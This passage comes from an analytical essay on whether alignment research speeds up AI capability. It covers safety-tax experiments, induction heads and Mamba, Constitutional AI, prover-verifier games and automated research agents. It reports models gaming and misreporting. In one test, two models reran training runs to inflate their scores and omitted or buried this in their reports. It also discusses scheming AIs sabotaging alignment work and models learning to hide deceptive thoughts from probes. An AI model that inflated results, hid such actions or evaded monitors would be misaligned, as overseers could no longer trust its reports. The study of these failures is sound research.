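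Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The rewriting experiment makes this doubtful, because it recovered 30 of the 39 points that the 7B model had lost, with almost the same drop in harmful answers. Most of the damage therefore came from training the model to imitate reasoning unlike its own, rather than from teaching it to refuse. Huang and colleagues had noticed a hint of this when they trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, whose examples came from a related DeepSeek model. It lost only one point of accuracy.

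Rewriting helped less with another safety dataset, STAR-1, raising reasoning accuracy in Xie and colleagues' tests only from 40.7% to 44.1%. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further by having the model generate its own safety examples from the start. This made a small Qwen model safer than a standard form of reinforcement learning did, with similar reasoning ability and much less training time.

### Training without the tax

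Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

T = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

where J is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. Their method tries to keep T at zero during training. At each step, the program works out one change to the parameters that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning.

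In a model with only two parameters, safety training might raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 2, while reasoning training raises the second by 1. Multiplying the two changes to each parameter and adding the products gives 3 × 0 + (−2) × 1 = −2, and a negative sum means a conflict. The program removes the conflicting part of the safety change, so safety training still raises the first parameter by 3 but leaves the second alone. In general, if s is the safety change and r is the reasoning change, the program replaces s with s − (s·r / |r|²) r whenever s·r is negative.

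This loses some of the safety signal, so Sun and colleagues also choose reasoning examples that conflict with that signal as little as possible. They report better safety than earlier methods and no loss of general reasoning ability on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The guarantee holds only for small steps and for the kinds of reasoning in the training data. The method also avoids a loss partly because it includes capability training, in mathematics and code, alongside safety training.

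These results fit the view of *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that a gain in one requires a loss in the other. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) is more pessimistic and defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss. It notes that the remedies it reviewed, such as averaging the parameters of models from before and after safety training, still left a small loss. Both surveys draw mainly on academic experiments. DeepSeek described the last stage of training its R1 model as improving helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together, so the tax on a commercial model may be much smaller than on a model that has just been trained on 1,000 refusals.

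### Can the tax be negative?

Sun and colleagues' formula counts any improvement in reasoning as a tax of zero. In 2024 some alignment researchers argued that a negative tax, where alignment improves capability, deserved serious consideration. Their main example was RLHF, which had made GPT-4 safer and more useful than its base model, so every leading company adopted it for commercial reasons. They hoped for better examples, such as designing AI systems to take other people's interests into account, which might make the systems kinder and better at working with people. Since companies were going to build more capable AI anyway, they thought the best alignment methods would be ones that every company would need to stay competitive.

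Critics replied that RLHF both teaches a model to answer questions, which makes it more useful and perhaps more dangerous, and teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. If raters rewarded only helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable, so the safety training still reduces capability even though RLHF as a whole does not. The experiments with reasoning models support this, since the training consisted almost entirely of refusals and capability fell substantially.

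Another objection was that companies compare a method with the best other use of the same money. Suppose an alignment method raises a model's capability score by two points, and spending the same amount on more training data would raise it by five. A company that cares only about capability would give up three points by choosing the alignment method.

The most important criticism was that alignment research could have a negative tax, making AI more useful on average, while a safe superhuman system remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. The defenders agreed that this was possible. They said they welcomed only methods that would pull companies away from unsafe designs, not every capability gain from alignment work. One critic went further and counted RLHF as a large positive tax, arguing that it hides deeper problems.

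### Adoption against acceleration

Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that companies might not adopt alignment techniques with a high "alignment tax", meaning a large loss of performance, and would then have a reason to keep using unaligned models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds that the tax includes the difficulty of changing how a company trains its models. Its method inserts machine-written documents into the pretraining data, which requires no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general capability.

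Suppose one method prevents 80% of a certain kind of misbehaviour but makes models noticeably worse, and only two of ten equally large companies adopt it. It then prevents 16% of the misbehaviour across all ten. All ten will probably adopt a weaker method that prevents 40% and also improves performance, so that method would prevent 40% overall. The second method is clearly better for reducing harm from today's models, but it also makes AI more useful and attracts more investment, which is the complaint about RLHF.

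Methods with a tax close to zero avoid most of this dilemma, and recent work suggests that researchers can often achieve this by choosing training data more carefully. But a model that keeps all its abilities and no longer produces embarrassing output is also easier to sell. How much a lower tax speeds up AI therefore depends partly on whether the company would otherwise have withheld the model or released it without the safety training.

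## Do interpretability and oversight research improve capability?

Tests of the alignment tax measure how safety training affects a single model. Alignment research can also affect capability through its findings, which other people can use to build better models. Claims of this kind are easy to make, so each one needs support from a citation, a statement by the designers, or a technical report on a released model. Such evidence exists for both interpretability and scalable oversight.

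### Induction heads

The best-documented case in interpretability concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up patterns from its input without changing its parameters. Most language models are transformers, which rely on units called attention heads. At each token, these heads give every earlier token a weight and copy information from the tokens with high weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If an article mentions Tim Rice and the word "Tim" appears again 500 words later, an "induction head" makes "Rice" more likely as the next word. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Rice" carries the information that it followed "Tim". The induction head then searches for a token that followed "Tim", finds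 "Rice" and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 34 transformers over the course of training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a short period early in training, along with most of the ability to learn in context. Disabling these heads in small models greatly reduced this ability. For large models, the evidence that induction heads explain most in-context learning was only correlational. A later experiment, in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), had similar results. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance at predicting made-up sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance.

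Olsson and colleagues had safety reasons for this work. They hoped that reverse-engineering models would help people anticipate dangerous behaviour, and they noted that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to predict. But anyone who wanted to replace attention could also read the paper as a description of what the replacement had to do.

### From H3 to Mamba

Researchers wanted to replace attention because it compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models avoid this by keeping a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updating it at each token. They needed less computation on long texts but were worse at modeling language.

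To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues gave small models two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). In one, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it had to remember several pairs and complete one of them. They chose these tasks because Olsson and colleagues had argued that the ability to solve them explains most in-context learning. Two existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new layer, H3, to solve both tasks. They then trained larger models on web text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better).

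| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% | – |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

The H3 layer computes

output = Q ⊙ S₂(S₁(K) ⊙ V)

where Q, K and V are three signals calculated from the input, S₁ and S₂ are state space models, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. S₁ remembers the last few tokens, so the inner multiplication can let "Rice" through only if "Tim" came just before it. S₂ then stores "Rice" for the rest of the text, and the outer multiplication releases it when "Tim" appears again. The layer does much the same job as the pair of attention heads that Olsson and colleagues described.

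Fu and colleagues, who designed H3, documented this link, but it may have mattered less than the table suggests. When they added two attention layers to H3, its perplexity fell to 19.6, better than a transformer's. Gated State Spaces, which had almost completely failed the induction task, reached 19.8 with the same addition. So in models with the two attention layers, designing the other layers around induction improved perplexity by only 0.2.

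In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) also used tasks "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" to guide the design of Hyena, a replacement for attention. Hyena models matched transformers of about 350 million parameters with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, Hyena ran 100 times faster than a highly optimised version of attention.

Ten months later, *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) found that designs like H3 and Hyena still did worse than attention on ordinary text, and that poor recall explained 82% of the gap. On words that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase, a transformer with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model with 1.4 billion. Interpretability research had led the designers to the right ability, but their artificial tests of it were too easy. Each test text required recalling only one fact,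 from a tiny vocabulary, whereas real text often requires recalling many.

Mamba, the most successful of these designs, came out the same month. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, write that they built on intuition from induction heads and from a task called selective copying. A simple state space model updates its state h with each new input x by the rule

hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + b·xₜ

If a is always 0.9, less than 0.003% of a name's original trace remains after 100 tokens. Mamba calculates its equivalents of a and b from each token, so it can keep a close to 1 and b close to 0 while it reads filler words, and it retains the name. With 3 billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size, and it generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

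But Gu and Dao were already working on this idea. They cite earlier attempts to make a model's memory depend on its input, including one of their own from 2020, and they connect the idea to the "gates" of older neural networks. Designers had kept a and b fixed mainly because this allowed a mathematical shortcut that made training fast. Much of Mamba's contribution was an algorithm that ran quickly on graphics chips without the shortcut, and induction heads did not help with designing it. Neural network researchers had also been working on associative recall since 1969, as Arora and colleagues explain. Dao also helped write the H3 and Hyena papers, so the three designs come from an overlapping group of researchers and are weaker evidence of wide influence than designs from three independent teams would be.

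### Mamba in released models

This line of research has reached models that people use. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super as a mixture of attention and Mamba-2 layers, and credits Mamba-2 to Dao and Gu. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company links the mixed design to high speed and the ability to handle up to a million tokens of text. In the 12-billion-parameter model described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), only about 8% of the layers, or roughly five out of 62, use attention.

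According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the latest Super model produces text 1.9 to 2.3 times as fast as two comparable Qwen models. Changes other than the Mamba layers also contributed to that speed. Storing numbers at lower precision, for example, made the model 2.4 times as fast as its own full-precision version. We can't tell from these comparisons how much the Mamba layers contributed, let alone how much of that contribution came from induction heads.

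### Interpretability as a training tool

More recent work uses interpretability directly in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make fewer false claims in long answers. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate how confident the model was in its claims. They used these estimates as the reward in reinforcement learning, instead of having another AI system check each claim. Hallucinations fell by 58%, and the method cost about a hundredth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

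This method makes a model more useful by reducing hallucinations. It trains the model to act on uncertainty it already represents internally rather than teaching it new facts, which is closer to improving its honesty than its knowledge. Prasad and colleagues present it more broadly, as a way to supervise open-ended tasks. A developer could try it on any quality that a model represents internally, including qualities unrelated to safety.

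Many alignment researchers object to using the outputs of interpretability tools to train models at all. If a probe detects deceptive thoughts and training penalises them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the probe misses. The model would then still be deceptive, and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to check it. In the hallucination experiment, the probe worked about as well on the trained model's activity as on the original model's, which suggests that training had not made the probe unreliable, though a longer or harder training run might.

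Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to predict what each piece of training data would teach a model and then control what the model learns from it. It concedes that a simple version of this fails, because a model blocked from learning a concept one way eventually learns it another way. Goodfire's 2026 applied papers range from tracing undesirable behaviour back to training data to speeding up the search for new materials.

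### How little the field may have contributed

Some alignment researchers doubt that interpretability has improved capability much. They point out that most advances came from trial and error at scale, and that a paper introducing a new method is poor evidence that the method is any good. In 2023 one of them added that, as far as he knew, no design credited to interpretability had stayed in use as models grew. NVIDIA's use of Mamba has since weakened that claim, though it doesn't show that Mamba would have been developed later without the research on induction heads.

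Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, thinks sceptics underrate the field. He credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, and a 2013 method for visualising image networks with leading its inventors to a record-breaking image classifier. He also counts informal analysis by engineers, such as the work that led to better ways of representing word positions in transformers. Interpretability defined this broadly has certainly improved AI, but much of it was capability research from the start and provides little evidence about the side effects of alignment work.

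Others think interpretability research has also influenced capability research in ways that citations don't record. In their view, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah changed the way many people picture neural networks, and this probably improved their decisions, much as a good algebra textbook does. They may be right, but sceptics reply that the intuitions that matter most for capability came from elsewhere, and no document could settle the disagreement.

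Potts is less confident about safety, and writes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used interpretability to find or fix the problem. If Potts is right, even a small contribution to capability could outweigh what interpretability has done for alignment.

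### The debate over publishing

H3 and Hyena started a debate in early 2023 about whether interpretability researchers should publish. Supporters of publishing argued that alignment is hard enough to need many people building on one another's work, and that newcomers and academics can't join the field if they can't read its research. Researchers also check their results more carefully if they expect outsiders to criticise them.

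Those who urged caution replied that nobody can withdraw an idea once it is online. A few findings probably account for most of the effects, good and bad, so five harmless papers are little evidence that the sixth will be too. Some also thought the field had done little damage only because its researchers understood so little about models. In their view, anyone who understood a language model well enough to detect deception could probably build a much better model.

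One compromise was to share riskier findings less widely. Researchers could freely publish another example of a known mechanism, or a method that only detects something, but they would first show a basic discovery about how networks compute to a few trusted colleagues. One critic favoured studying how models represent values over trying to understand everything inside them. He argued that broad exploration mostly turns up capability improvements, because those are easier to find and more people are looking for them. Another researcher replied that if capability improvements are easy to find, one more adds little, while a workable idea for a hard problem such as alignment could be very valuable.

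Induction heads partly support this answer. A cautious reviewer would have withheld such a basic discovery. But the designers of H3 could have taken associative recall from the older literature, so withholding it would probably have delayed them only a little. It would also have kept the result from the many people who later tested it.

### How AI feedback replaces human ratings

Scalable oversight research can improve capability more directly, because any method that judges a model's outputs can also supply the reward for training it. Anthropic's December 2022 paper on Constitutional AI is an example. The researchers wanted to make a model harmless without asking people to rate thousands of harmful answers, so they wrote a list of principles (the "constitution") and used it to train the model in two stages.

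The first stage produces better training examples. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request. The researchers then show it one of the principles and ask it to criticise its answer, then rewrite it to address the criticism. They repeat this several times with different principles and fine-tune a base model on the final versions.

The second stage replaces the human raters of harmlessness with an AI judge. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and the judge reads both along with a principle and a question about which is better. The researchers train a reward model on the probability the judge gives each answer. If the judge prefers answer A with 80% probability, the reward model learns to score A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points. Reinforcement learning then works as it does in RLHF. The AI judge supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness,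 and people still supplied about 135,000 for helpfulness.

Anthropic's competitors also adopted this alignment method. In 2023 Google researchers, citing Anthropic's paper, used AI ratings instead of human ones to train models to summarise text. People preferred these summaries to a supervised model's about 70% of the time, and preferred summaries from RLHF models to the supervised model's about as often. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2024 technical report that it used "the constitutional AI approach" to train its leading model, V3, on questions without a definite answer, with V3's own votes as the feedback. DeepSeek credits this with a significant improvement in subjective evaluations.

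In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that Anthropic later also had AI write tests and search for harmful behaviour. He suspects Anthropic now relies too heavily on AI help to know reliably whether its current models deceive it.

### Criteria, critics and verifiers

An AI judge can also grade answers against a checklist for one task, rather than a constitution's general principles. For a medical question, an answer might gain points for asking about other medicines and lose points for inventing a dosage. The judge marks each item, and the total becomes the reward. Researchers at Scale AI, a data company, tested this in 2025. On a medical benchmark, their best model scored about 30% higher than one trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. But the benchmark also graded answers by checklist, so part of the gain may reflect practice for that kind of test. The Chinese company Moonshot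 AI reported the same year that its Kimi K2 model graded its own open-ended answers against written criteria during training.

Critic models help human judges rather than replace them. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. People who reviewed code with its help did better than people without it 60% of the time. OpenAI presented this as oversight research, and also announced that it was starting to use such models to help people rate answers for RLHF.

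Capability researchers had been working on similar ideas. In 2021 another OpenAI team trained a "verifier" to pick the best of many attempted solutions to school mathematics problems. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. If a model solves a problem in 25% of its attempts, four independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 68% of the time. Picking one of the four at random would still give a correct answer only 25% of the time, so any improvement depends on how well the verifier identifies correct solutions.

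### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

The most intriguing reported transfer from oversight research to capability is also one of the least documented. In July 2024, OpenAI researchers, including Jan Leike, who had led the company's alignment work, published a paper on "prover-verifier games". They wanted strong models to write solutions that weaker models and people could check. A small model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it played a "sneaky" role.

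Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, though worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training for clear solutions led to somewhat lower accuracy than training for correct answers alone, so the method as published had a positive alignment tax for a company that cares only about correct answers.

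A year later *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had been developing a "universal verifier" to grade answers during the training of its newer models. Commentators soon connected this with the 2024 paper. The two share a general idea and come from the same company, but the news report described a model that looks things up to check another model's answers, while the paper used a game between provers and a small verifier. OpenAI could also have drawn on its 2021 work on verifiers. It is plausible but unproven that alignment research contributed to the later training.

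### Is checking the next bottleneck?

In *What just happened?*, Ngo predicts that overseeing tasks nobody can yet check reliably "might be the next big capabilities bottleneck". He expects most work on such oversight to be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to oversee much more capable ones.

Developers' behaviour fits the first half of this prediction. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others have built judges for open-ended tasks, which they would have little reason to do if automatic checks were enough. NVIDIA's results in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also suggest that better checking improves performance. When the Super model made several attempts in parallel and verified its own work, its score rose from 62.7% to 71.9% on a benchmark of command-line tasks and from 24.6% to 34.5% on a benchmark of long programming tasks. But these are software tasks, where running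 the code often shows whether it works, and the results combine the effects of extra attempts and self-checking. This evidence doesn't show that checking limits AI more than a shortage of chips or data does. To test that, a developer would have to improve only the judge, keep the model and computing budget the same, and have independent experts grade the results.

The RLHF formula shows why Ngo could be right about the second half of the prediction, which concerns a judge that makes mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a model's research reports are sound, and 1% are unsound but so persuasive that the judge scores them one point higher than the sound ones. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a persuasive report over a sound one by about 148, so the model then writes almost 15 persuasive reports for every sound one. A small flaw in the judge can therefore do little harm when people use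 the judge to choose among a few answers, but a lot of harm when a model trains against it for a long time. Developers will notice obviously bad reports, so the danger is greatest on subjects where the model's expertise exceeds that of every reader.

### Why oversight results spread more easily

| | Induction heads | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| What other people reused | A test of what a design must do | A complete way to produce rewards |
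| First documented reuse | Under 10 months (H3) | About 9 months (Google) |
| Use in another developer's released model | About 3½ years (Nemotron Nano 2), through Mamba | 2 years (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Related capability work | Associative recall, gates, linear attention | Verifiers for school mathematics |

Other researchers built on both ideas within a year, but induction heads took much more work to apply. Knowing how attention recalls a phrase doesn't tell an engineer how to build a fast substitute, and the designers of Mamba still had to invent one. A company that already uses RLHF can adopt AI feedback by having a model supply the ratings instead of people. This saves money immediately, and the same model can rate helpfulness, legal research or persuasion as easily as harmlessness.

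Other researchers were pursuing similar work in both fields, so alignment researchers probably brought the capability gains forward by less than the dates in the table might suggest. Overlap with capability research is harder to avoid in oversight, because a judge that could recognise good work on any task would be extremely valuable even to a company with no interest in safety. An interpretability researcher can choose to study how a model represents deception instead of how it recalls names.

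## Can AI be made better at alignment research alone?

The overlap is greater still when AI systems do the research themselves. Alignment and capability experiments both usually involve writing code, training or testing a model, noticing when a run has gone wrong and working out what the results mean. One alignment researcher described most of the work in both fields as ordinary machine learning, which language models would speed up about equally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company uses AI in its own research, makes a more hopeful version of this point, that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher.

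OpenAI and Anthropic are building such systems anyway. People who want them to help alignment more than capability can ask the companies to use more of the AI labour for alignment, or train models in the skills that alignment needs most. The second idea caused a long argument in 2026, because alignment researchers would be making AI more capable on purpose.

### What agents do inside the companies

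OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In November OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results varied a lot with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training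 runs but failed 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

The people OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. In the September figures, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote.

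Anthropic has seen a similar change. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results, where AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to nearly perfect scores 15 months later. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. METR, an outside testing group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had historically (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

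None of these figures shows whether alignment research gains as much as capability research. OpenAI, for example, counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure, so its averages could hide a large difference between teams.

### Inventing a training method

Coming up with a new idea is harder than finishing a task that somebody else has specified. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models can do it. The group chose a recent paper on self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no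 internet access.

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the task's rules, that figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and the records of their reasoning show that they knew this would inflate the result. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol left its reruns out of its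 report.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper but still did not match its results. Neither did Fable 5 when the testers gave it the text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, as well as having them, is still a bottleneck. This was a single task, and they stress that progress has been very fast. But the exaggeration matters especially for alignment. Epoch's staff could catch it because they had a clear score and a published result to compare it with, and alignment researchers often have neither.

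### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Anthropic gave its agents a problem from alignment itself: how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

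Suppose the weak teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong student would reach 80% with perfect training. If the student reaches 64.6% after learning only from the teacher, the PGR is 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

Anthropic says two of its researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. The teacher and student were small open models from the Qwen family. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. The Decoder, a news site, reports that each copy had its own workspace, a deliberately vague starting direction, a forum shared with the others and access to a server that scored its attempts. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the copies reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

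The agents had far more time than the people did. Two researchers working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. But the agents' time cost only $22 an hour. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. They say alignment has many more promising ideas than people to work on them, so cheap labour would remove its main constraint.

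However, the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model, according to The Decoder. The agents may have found a method that only suited one small student model and one dataset. An experienced researcher might have been more suspicious of a method that worked so well so quickly, though human researchers also publish results that fail to transfer.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to limit the benefits to alignment research. PGR rises when the student gets better at its task, so a method with a high PGR on large models would let any company train a strong model on cheap, unreliable labels, whether or not it cared about supervising superhuman AI.

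In a follow-up, Anthropic had Claude, working alone, train models to score better on public benchmarks of common alignment failures such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks. These scores are closer to what alignment researchers care about, but Anthropic admits that it is enormously hard to measure whether alignment research has succeeded. A model can score better on a deception benchmark by becoming more honest or by learning what the benchmark measures.

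### Why capability research may be easier to automate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research tasks by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear numerical score has improved. In "normal science", they ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or makes new predictions, or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to think about whether the argument is right, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

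A lot of capability research consists of trying to raise a measurable score. Alignment research includes plenty of normal science, which Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate fairly well, but some of its central questions are conceptual. Anthropic's experiment used a measurable score for one of those questions, which is probably a large part of why the agents did so well.

This difference could widen the gap between the fields even if every company gave both the same AI tools. Suppose AI does the easily measured parts of a project ten times as fast as people and doesn't help with the rest. If 80% of a capability project is easy to measure, the project takes 20% + 8% = 28% of its former time, so it goes 3.6 times as fast. If 40% of an alignment project is easy to measure, it takes 60% + 4% = 64% of its former time and goes only 1.6 times as fast.

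A pessimist about automation argued that capability research will always be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately judge capability by revenue, or later by how many chips and how much electricity an AI-run economy produces, but people must ultimately rely on their own fallible judgement to assess alignment. Capability researchers can also recover from nearly any failure and try again, whereas a failure to align a very powerful system may be final. If so, no amount of effort to automate alignment research will remove the danger, and the pessimist concluded that societies need laws or strong norms to slow capability research.

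Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because poor evaluation slows down other fields too. Companies that want AI to do biology or design better AI will also need ways to judge work without a simple score, so they will pay for solutions. He acknowledges that mistakes may matter less in those fields and that the solutions may come too late. But he thinks people could automate the testable parts of alignment first. The automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to judge AI work, how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones and how to detect deception. Better evaluation would make it safer to automate the conceptual parts.

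His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that safely does every mental task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do the same job. It also doesn't require people to hand over control, since they could keep checking the research and step in when they saw a problem.

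The plan becomes much harder if the AIs doing the research are scheming, or secretly pursuing power. They might sabotage alignment research or withhold good ideas while doing excellent work on capability. Their performance in the two fields would then be weak evidence of which was harder to automate. Carlsmith still wants developers to slow capability research, because even an honest AI needs time and computing power to finish the alignment research.

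### Training the skills that alignment lacks

Some alignment researchers want to reduce the gap by making models better at philosophical and conceptual reasoning. They expect people to eventually hand over much of alignment research to AI, and think this would be safer with less capable systems. That would require AI to be good enough at vague, difficult questions before it becomes very powerful in other ways. Others hope that AI with better strategic judgement could help people recognise when to stop building more powerful systems.

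One critic found that current models are bad at alignment research for much the same reasons that they are bad at AI research in general. In both fields, they hold poorly justified beliefs, reason badly about messy concepts and become unreliable when there is no answer to check against. Fixing any of these faults would speed up AI research as a whole. The critic accepted that philosophy is a narrower skill, but doubted that a model could become good at it without also getting better at the imprecise thinking needed to, say, design a new network.

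The critic also thought the bottleneck was trust rather than skill. People can hand over alignment research only to a system that is both skilled and trustworthy. More capable models will probably acquire the skill by default, but nobody knows how to make them trustworthy, and today's models still flatter users and depart from their developers' written principles. The critic would rather work on making models less aware of when they are being tested, or on understanding the later stages of pretraining. These projects seemed just as useful for a handover and less likely to speed up AI development.

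A defender replied that current models are trustworthy enough for extra skill to be useful. In his experience, Claude Opus 5.5 helps much more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did, largely because of ordinary capability work. Some misalignment also has to be fixed with methods that look like ordinary capability research, such as building graders that are harder for a model to cheat. And although AIs that are better at research may shorten the time left for alignment, they also do more alignment work in that time.

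The critic argued that campaigners for a pause would gain little from having better models six months earlier, because the models would not much speed up passing a bill through Congress, raising funds, or building ways to verify how other countries use their chips. An AI that was good at lobbying could also help companies lobby against a pause, and the companies would have the best models and the most computing power. The defender proposed training AI to assess whether a pause is needed, rather than how to win support for one, because this should help whichever side is right.

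### How far does practice in philosophy spread?

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by measuring how much training in one subject improves performance in others. Some improvements have transferred widely. Training on logic problems has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and chain-of-thought prompting led to reasoning models. The effects of alignment training can also spread, as they did when Anthropic trained a model on chats about ethical dilemmas.

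Narrow training data often has much less effect. When the defender proposed datasets to make models better at philosophy, capability researchers tended to answer that these would not help much because philosophy was too far from what customers ask for. They told him that small amounts of training on one type of task typically do not generalise very far, unlike pretraining on an enormous variety of text. He regards training to follow instructions and prompts for longer reasoning as exceptions.

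His team also saw that a model can fail to apply a skill to a new subject. While the team was preparing questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice, an older Claude model sometimes made mistakes such as preferring an action "because 0>1", even though it could do arithmetic well elsewhere. A few good examples might teach it to use that arithmetic when a question also mentions consciousness or free will, which would make it better at philosophy without making it better at mathematics.

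Creativity is a harder case, because both fields need it. The defender thinks checkable tasks are the best way to teach it. A model can attempt a problem a billion times, and an automatic check will reliably reward the one attempt with an original idea that works. In philosophy, nobody could pick the best attempt out of the billion, so training would mostly reward noise or arguments that fool the grader. A company that wanted creative AI engineers would therefore have little reason to train them on philosophy. The same argument makes it doubtful that anyone can train very good AI philosophers.

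None of these examples tests the question directly. For a better test, a developer could train one copy of a model on recorded discussions between philosophers and another on the same amount of unrelated text. Experts would grade both copies' philosophical work without knowing which copy produced it, and both copies would attempt a research task like Epoch's. If the first copy scored ten points higher than the second at philosophy but only half a point higher at AI research, the critic would have little reason to worry about this kind of data. If it scored five points higher at both, that would support the critic's view that the fields share a bottleneck.

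Finding out whether data can improve alignment research alone would not tell us whether training methods can. The defender agrees that new training techniques usually work on many subjects, so a company could apply one that succeeded in philosophy to engineering. He therefore favours collecting data, building tests, or doing the routine work of adapting existing AI feedback to philosophy. The critic would reply that even a dataset can show other developers what is possible.

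### Opportunity costs and a rare language

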